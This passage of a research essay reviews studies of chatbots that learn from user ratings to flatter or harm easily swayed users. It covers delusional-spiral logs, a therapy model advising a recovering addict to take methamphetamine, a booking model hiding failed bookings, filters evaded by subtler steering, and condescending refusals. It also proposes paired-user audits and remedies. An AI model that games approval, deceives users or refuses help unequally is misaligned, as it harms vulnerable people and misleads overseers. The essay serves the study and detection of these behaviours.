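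Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a kind of reward model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. On artificial prompts, it sometimes preferred the answer with more disempowerment potential. So even a reward designed to protect users may not offset the influence of their ratings.

The figure of one in 300 suggests how rare gameable users could be, but it isn't an estimate of their number, because someone in crisis may badly want honest advice. If one user in 300 were gameable, and a wrong guess lost a model as much approval as a right one gained, a cue would have to be more than 299 times as common among gameable users as among everyone else for acting on it to increase approval overall. If 2% of users were gameable, the cue would have to be more than 49 times as common.

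### People who spiralled into delusions

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines some of the most serious cases. It covers 391,562 messages from 19 people who said, or whose families said, that chatbot use had harmed them psychologically. Many of the 19 came from a support group. Most of the conversations were with GPT-4o, and 11.8% were with GPT-5.

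A Gemini model labelled the messages for 28 kinds of behaviour, and its labels matched the human majority 77.9% of the time. It found sycophancy in more than 70% of the chatbots' messages by one count in the paper and more than 80% by another. The definition was broad and included summarising the user's words to show understanding. But in 37.5% of their messages, the chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas.

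The chatbots often handled crises badly. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or enabled self-harm in 9.9%. For the 82 messages about harming other people, the paper gives the rate of encouragement as 33.3% in one place and 17% in another.

These logs show that chatbots can flatter very vulnerable people intensely and for a long time, but the study has no comparison group, so we can't tell whether the chatbots flattered them more than other users. The researchers also left out logs without signs of delusion, so they would have missed a vulnerable user whom a chatbot had talked out of a false belief.

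The study measures how long conversations lasted, though it has no ratings. After either side sent a message expressing romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. The romance may have kept people talking, or people who were already absorbed may have been more likely to become romantic. OpenAI's A/B tests measured usage patterns as well as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so behaviour that keeps people talking could in principle help a model get released, even though chatbot companies often say they don't optimise for time spent.

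Heavy use could also give a small group more influence over training, because that influence depends on the group's share of ratings, not its share of users. The 19 people in this study averaged more than 20,000 messages each. If 2% of an assistant's users were gameable and each rated five times as many answers as an ordinary user, they would supply about 9% of all ratings. A cue would then need to be only about 10 times as common among them as among other users, instead of 49 times, for acting on it to be worthwhile.

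Flattery might itself increase that share. In experiments that Cheng and colleagues published in *Science*, people rated sycophantic answers more highly, and according to *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, such answers also increased their trust in the AI and dependence on it. If people who enjoy flattery return more often and others leave, the ratings will increasingly come from the first group. That would push a model towards more flattery for everyone and make targeting more rewarding.

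### The missing link to training

To connect ratings with targeting in a real product, researchers would need to know how a model treated susceptible users before and after training on ratings. Anthropic's data include part of what they would need, since they cover both ratings and signs of vulnerability. In the rated conversations, moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common over the year, especially after May 2025, around when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. But Sharma and colleagues don't attribute the rise to any model. Different people may have started giving feedback, or users may have come to trust the assistant more.

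OpenAI had a better opportunity to test this in April 2025, when it released a model trained with the new thumbs signal and withdrew it within days. It could have compared conversations from those days with conversations from the week before to see whether flattery had increased more for users who seemed dependent on the assistant or closed to disagreement. OpenAI reported no such comparison in either of its accounts. The comparison couldn't have isolated the effect of the ratings anyway, because the update also changed several other things. Isolating it would have required a second version of the model with every change except the thumbs signal.

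## How can targeting be detected, and which remedies work?

The best way to detect targeting is to give a model the same request from two users who differ in one respect and compare the answers. Ordinary safety tests will probably miss it, because they average over users or leave out user information. Williams and colleagues tried two remedies during training, and neither reliably stopped the harmful behaviour. Changes to ratings and memory might work better, but most of the evidence for them comes from research on other problems.

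### Why averages miss it

Suppose a model gives harmful answers only to the 2% of users who show a certain cue, and only when a certain subject comes up. If the test users are a representative sample, 2% of the answers on that subject are harmful. If the subject comes up in one conversation in twenty, the rate across all conversations is 0.1%. If no test user shows the cue, the rate is close to zero, however many questions the test set contains.

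A model that gave every user a harmful answer 2% of the time would have the same average as the targeting model. But a user who has had one harmful answer on the subject from the targeting model will get another next time, while with the other model the chance is still 2%. A developer who follows the same users over several conversations could therefore check whether harmful answers are concentrated among certain users, without knowing the cue that triggers the targeting. Harmful answers can also cluster because some people ask riskier questions, so clustering would only be a reason to look more closely.

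Williams and colleagues tested their trained models on three public benchmarks. In the first, the model answers quiz questions with and without a hint such as "I think the answer is" plus a wrong answer. In the second, it gives feedback on a poem, an argument or a maths solution, and the benchmark measures whether the feedback is kinder when the user claims to like the work. In the third, it finishes sentences, which are scored for toxicity. Even models trained only on gameable users often scored about the same as before training. The therapy model trained with 2% gameable users showed no difference from the model before training.

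These scores may have stayed flat because the tests lacked the trigger, since a quiz question doesn't come with a profile of a dependent user. This is more likely than the harmful behaviour being confined to the situations in training, because the researchers found that the behaviour often carried over to new problems, and sometimes to quite different tasks. For example, a model trained to give risky advice also lied about failed bookings.

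### Adding safety data and filtering conversations

Mixing examples from public safety datasets into every round of training helped little in the therapy setting, even when safety data made up as much as 75% of the training data. It improved the benchmark scores, though, so a company that relied on those scores would think it had made the model safer.

Safety data may have failed because it doesn't contradict what the model learns from gameable users. A model can learn to refuse dangerous requests in general but make an exception for people with a certain kind of profile. Unless the safety examples include such profiles, the model can do both and still fit the training data.

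The researchers also had a second model, GPT-4o mini, read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training, whatever rating the user had given. They tried filtering with a general instruction, with a list of written principles, and with a harm score from 1 to 5 with a cut-off at 2. In another version, they used the harmful conversations as bad examples instead of removing them. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was best in every setting, and in some settings the trained model learned subtler ways of steering users.

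The filter was poor at detecting subtle steering, even with help. In the booking setting, for example, its input included the failed booking, and its instructions classed hiding errors from the user as deceptive.

In the therapy setting, the filter removed most of the openly harmful conversations, but the model still learned to produce harmful answers from the borderline ones that remained. Removing a conversation doesn't penalise the behaviour in it. If gameable users give the best ratings to the most indulgent of the remaining answers, training still pushes the model towards indulgence, and it can become more indulgent than any example it was trained on. Using harmful conversations as examples of what to avoid adds a penalty, but only for harm the filter recognises.

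### What the reasoning traces showed

Williams and colleagues trained a therapy model with 10% gameable users, then had it write out its reasoning before answering. In one comparison, a restaurant owner three days off methamphetamine asked whether a small dose would help him get through the week. When his profile described him as dependent on the chatbot, the model wrote in its reasoning that he needed the drug to keep his job, and it told him to take it. When the profile said he was willing to examine how his addiction affected his family, the reasoning covered the danger of relapse, and the model suggested exercise or meditation.

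The model almost always justified harmful answers as good for the user. The researchers tried to rule out that justification with a profile stating that thousands of doctors were certain the user would die if he took the drug. The model still recommended the drug in 19 of 20 attempts. In rare cases, its reasoning explicitly mentioned exploiting the user's vulnerabilities.

A developer who searched the model's reasoning for plans to manipulate people would miss most of the harm, because the reasoning behind it mostly reads like concern for the user. Comparing the reasoning for two matched users is more informative, since it shows the model justifying opposite advice to otherwise identical people.

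Even then, the written reasoning may not be what produced the answer. Williams and colleagues trained the model without reasoning, and its first explanations were vague. The researchers then wrote a prompt telling it to keep asking itself why it held each goal, which may have led it to make up motives. Asking for reasoning also changed the model's behaviour in the booking setting, where it stopped inventing successful bookings but still didn't mention the error.

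*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin et al., 2026) gives an example of a cue that changes a model's decisions, usually without appearing in its reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4 assessed versions of loan applications that differed only in one sentence about the applicant's religion. It approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. When the decision changed between versions, it cited religion in its reasoning in only 12.4% of cases. In one case where the decision changed, it called the applicant's debts too high in one version and acceptable in the other, although the figures were identical.

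### Comparing answers to paired users

An audit that compares answers doesn't depend on the model's account of itself. Changing one sentence in a memory profile is the simplest case, and a full audit could work like this:

1. Choose messages for which a flattering answer and an honest one would clearly differ.
2. Write two user profiles, or two versions of an earlier conversation, that differ in one cue.
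3. Send each message with each version, starting a new conversation every time. Repeat this many times, because a model's answers vary by chance.
4. Have someone grade the answers without knowing which version produced them.
5. Count how often the answer was harmful with one version but not the other, and check whether one direction is more common.
6. Run the same audit on the model as it was before approval training.

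For step 5, Arcuschin and colleagues use McNemar's test, which ignores pairs where both answers were harmful or both were fine. If *b* is the number of pairs in which only the first version led to harm, and *c* the number in which only the second did, the test calculates

(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*).

Suppose an auditor sends 1,000 messages, and the answer is harmful only with the dependent user's profile in 60 cases and only with the independent user's profile in 30. The test statistic is (60 − 30)² / (60 + 30), or 10. If the cue made no difference, a statistic at least this large would occur about 0.16% of the time, which is strong evidence if the auditor tested only one cue. An auditor who tests 100 cues should expect some large results by chance. A common correction divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of cues, giving 0.05%. The statistic would then have to be about 12.1, so this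 cue would not meet the threshold.

Grading is difficult because a grader with information about the users could report a difference between two users who received identical answers. Williams and colleagues' grader, for example, often counted encouragement to overspend as harmful only if it had information showing that the user was gullible.

A grader without information about the user can miss harm. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) collected answers to health and money questions from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Another model rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, once without information about the user and once with a particular person's profile. For highly vulnerable people, scores for the same answers fell from about 5 (safe) to about 3 (somewhat unsafe) when the grader had the profile. The researchers didn't check these ratings against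 a large set of expert judgements, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

Auditors could grade an assistant's answers twice, first without seeing the user's profile and then with it. The first round would show whether the answers differ between users, and the second would show whether the differences leave users better or worse off. Some differences are desirable. For example, an assistant should warn a person in debt about a risky investment more firmly than it warns a rich person.

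Unequal treatment can also harm people without flattering them. In an early audit, *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put short biographies before multiple-choice questions. GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 all did worse on a test of common misconceptions when the biography described someone with little education or a non-native English speaker. Claude refused to answer almost 11% of the time for foreign users with little education, compared with 3.6% without a biography, and some of its refusals mocked or patronised the user. The researchers suggest that human ratings may be part of the cause, but people are unlikely to rate condescending refusals highly.

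Another comparison could help distinguish flattery from a change of judgement. In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026), models first judged a person's actions independently and then answered that person directly. The direct answers tended to soften or omit negative judgements. An auditor could measure the gap between the independent judgement and the direct answer for each of the two paired users. If the judgement was the same for both users but the answer was softened only for the dependent one, the model would be adjusting what it told that user without changing its assessment.

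### Which cues to vary

Auditors could start with traits that plausibly make someone gameable, such as dependence on the assistant, dislike of contradiction or a history of rating flattering answers highly. They should put each trait in the stored profile in some tests and only in the wording of the conversation in others, because a model may respond to a trait in one place and not the other. They should also test changes that ought not to affect the answers, such as a new hobby, to measure how much the answers vary anyway.

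Even a sensible list of cues would have missed the colour red, which identified gameable users in one experiment by Williams and colleagues. Arcuschin and colleagues partly solve this problem by automating the choice of cues. A language model reads 30 of the inputs and proposes attributes that might affect decisions. It then writes versions of the inputs with more or less of each attribute, and another model rejects attributes whose versions also change something else. The system tests the remaining attributes on increasingly large samples of up to 2,500 inputs, and drops those that are unlikely to reach statistical significance.

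In tests of seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions, the system found known effects of gender and race, and new effects of attributes such as Spanish fluency and formal writing. The hiring effects it flagged were about 3 to 5 percentage points. But it proposes attributes that look relevant to the task, so it could miss an effect of favourite colour on advice about smoking. It also tests yes-or-no decisions, which are easier to compare than conversations.

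To catch arbitrary cues, a company could use its ratings to select one group of users who have rewarded flattery and another who have rewarded honesty, then send the model the same new messages with each group's real profiles. If the model flattered the first group more, something in those profiles would be causing it, even if nobody could tell what. The company could then remove details one by one to find the cause. This method would have identified the colour red as a cue. However, it requires the company to sort its customers by how easily they can be gamed, and such a list would be dangerous if misused.

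### Who can run the audits

Only the company has the ratings, the real profiles and the versions of the model from before and after training. Williams and colleagues point out that using a model to look for harmful answers works properly only on inputs like those used in training, because other inputs may not contain what triggers those answers. Outsiders can write fictional profiles and show that a model treats two users differently, but without the earlier version of the model they can't show that approval training caused the difference.

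Outside researchers also tend to test something slightly different from what the public uses. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) cites a review in which 96% of 113 studies of sycophancy tested models mainly through APIs, the connections companies provide for software developers. Klem and Peters sent the same messages through APIs and the consumer versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek.

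The consumer versions were generally more sycophantic than the API versions. In the most extreme case, the odds of a sycophantic answer were 7.56 times as high, which would raise a rate of 30% to 76%. DeepSeek showed the opposite pattern on moral conflicts. When the researchers presented each conflict from both sides, it told both people they were in the right 43% of the time in the consumer version and 82.3% through the API.

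Klem and Peters released a program called SycoUI that automatically sends messages through chatbots' consumer websites, so outsiders can audit the actual products. They used a fresh conversation for every message, so their results don't show what months of memory would do. To test that, auditors could create accounts, give them different histories and then ask each one the same questions.

In *When Chatbots Accommodate*, Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead analysed about 47,000 messages from real conversations with GPT-4.1, Character.AI and Replika, along with users' scores for depression, anxiety and loneliness. They sorted users' messages into five kinds and the chatbots' replies into seven, then estimated how likely each kind of reply was after each kind of message. GPT-4.1 asked fewer questions of users at high psychological risk, and Replika gave more advice to users who were strongly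 attached to it.

The researchers call these comparisons exploratory. Two messages that both count as distress can differ widely in content, so the users' own words may explain the difference. The model that labelled the replies also identified only about a third of those in which a chatbot pushed back, set a boundary or referred the user elsewhere. Data like these are most useful for suggesting cues to test in a paired audit.

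A company could also try to detect targeting inside the model by training a probe to predict from its activations which users reward flattery. But the wording of a conversation may predict this as well as the probe does, as Garg found with earlier probes for age and gender. He suggests testing probes on conversations whose wording doesn't reveal the attribute. Chen and colleagues' original study also used probes to change the model's representation of the user, which could help test whether that representation affects how much the model flatters.

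### Changing who gives the ratings, and when

Remedies can remove either the cue or the reward for acting on it. The most direct way to remove the reward is to collect ratings from people the model knows nothing about. A stranger would read the smoker's conversation and rate the answer, so the smoker's wish for permission would no longer affect the score.

The evidence that this works is indirect. Chatbot Arena's users favoured agreement with false moral claims and Community Alignment's annotators didn't, but the two datasets also differed in their instructions and in what people asked.

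Raters who are strangers don't know what suits a particular user, such as whether the user likes short answers or dark jokes. They could see the user's profile and take a vulnerability into account, as long as the model learned nothing about the raters. They would need clear instructions, or they might reward whatever they thought the user wanted to hear. The strongest objection to using strangers is that they can be fooled too, so a model may still learn tricks that work on everyone.

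Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose a milder change, which is to recruit more representative raters and rebalance the ratings before training so that the ratings don't reward agreement when the user needs correcting. This would keep more of what users like. But somebody has to decide which claims need correcting, which is difficult in a quarrel between two people. A company also can't rebalance the data for a cue it hasn't noticed.

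Companies could also ask users for a second rating later, when they know how things turned out. The gameable smoker rates encouragement 9 and honest advice 4 at the time. Suppose a month later he would rate encouragement 3 and honest advice 7. If the later rating has weight *w* and the first has weight 1 − *w*, encouragement scores 9 − 6*w* and honest advice scores 4 + 3*w*. Honest advice scores higher only if *w* is above 5/9, or about 56%, so weighting the two ratings equally would still reward the model for encouraging him to smoke.

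OpenAI plans to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, but the plan isn't evidence that doing so works. It can fail, as it did in Williams and colleagues' advice environment, where risky choices turned out well and delayed ratings therefore rewarded the model for encouraging them. A later rating helps only if the harm has become apparent by then.

Delayed ratings preserve personal tastes and could protect vulnerable users whose regrets come later. But they are slow to collect, and many people won't reply, perhaps including those the advice harmed most. More seriously, some users never regret bad advice. A woman whose assistant persuades her that her sister is to blame for everything may be just as grateful a year later. Delayed ratings are therefore a better remedy for gameable users than for persuadable ones.

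### Withholding memory

An assistant could leave out stored notes that might stop it from correcting the user. Pulipaka and colleagues tested two ways of choosing which notes a model receives. The first left out notes whose similarity to the question fell below a threshold. In the second, another model chose the notes. They measured three kinds of failure: letting a note from one part of the user's life wrongly affect an answer about another, sycophancy, and not using a note that would have helped.

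| Method | Irrelevant notes affect the answer | Sycophancy | Helpful notes not used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raising the similarity threshold from 0% to 60% | 50% → 0% | 88% → 14% | 20% → 97% |
| Having a second model choose the notes | 50% → 31% | Almost no change | 19% → 27% |

The strict threshold reduced sycophancy mostly by giving up the benefits of memory. The second model kept most of those benefits, but it probably let through the beliefs that cause sycophancy, since they were relevant. For example, if a manager asks how to choose between job candidates, a note that she trusts intuition over data looks relevant.

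Instructions offered a better compromise between reducing sycophancy and keeping the benefits of memory. Pulipaka and colleagues used an automatic method to improve the prompt that tells a model how to use its notes about a user. The resulting prompt told the model to sort notes by relevance and never to treat the user's beliefs as facts. It kept more of the benefits than telling the model to ignore notes unless they were strictly necessary. However, these tests measured sycophancy towards all users, so they don't show whether better instructions would stop a model that had learned from approval training to target easily influenced users.

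The main objection to withholding memory is that good advice often depends on it. A note that a smoker has been trying to quit since January gives the assistant a reason to discourage him from smoking. Kempermann and colleagues found that even adding up to five personal facts to a question didn't make the answers as safe for vulnerable users as they had seemed when judged without context. This was true both for facts that professionals considered important and for facts that users said they would be likely to mention.

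A more selective approach would let the assistant use stored notes but leave them out of its input during training on users' ratings. The model then could not learn which notes are associated with liking flattery. It could still learn similar associations from the conversation itself, and might apply them to notes with similar content.

### Removing personal details

Anonymising the input, by deleting names, places and ages, does even less to remove the relevant cues. Zaman and Garimella's model could often infer gender from chat histories after they had removed the messages that stated it. A smoker who asks whether a few cigarettes would be so terrible reveals what he wants to hear without giving any personal details, and an assistant can't delete that cue without deleting the question. Removing details also makes answers less useful when they depend on the user's age or country. If anonymisation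 did hide which users are gameable, the model might flatter everyone instead, as in Zhang and colleagues' experiment.

Rules against inferring sensitive traits have a similar weakness. They don't normally cover a fondness for praise, and a model can use a harmless detail that correlates with it. If the rules covered education and language, they could still reduce the unequal treatment that Poole-Dayan and colleagues found. But they can also make people less safe, because an assistant that isn't allowed to infer that a user is a child or in crisis can't take extra care. A better rule might allow such inferences to protect users but not to win approval. Enforcing it would require paired audits, since both uses begin with the same inference.

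### The EU's ban on exploiting vulnerabilities

The European Union's AI Act bans two practices that could include targeting, and both bans have applied since February 2025. Article 5(1)(a) covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. Article 5(1)(b) covers exploiting people's vulnerabilities "due to their age, disability or a specific social or economic situation" to distort their behaviour materially. Both bans can apply even if nobody intended the distortion, but the practice must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Being easily led isn't one of the vulnerabilities listed in (b), and the European Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude any that aren't listed. Article 5(1)(b) could therefore protect a man whose dementia or desperate poverty makes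 him easy to influence, but probably not a healthy, financially secure adult who likes praise. Article 5(1)(a) is more likely to protect the second man because it doesn't require a particular vulnerability. A company might reply that a habit its model learned from ratings isn't "purposefully" manipulative, although the Commission accepts in its guidelines that a system can learn manipulative techniques without anyone intending it to. Ordinary flattery would rarely cause enough harm to fall under either ban.
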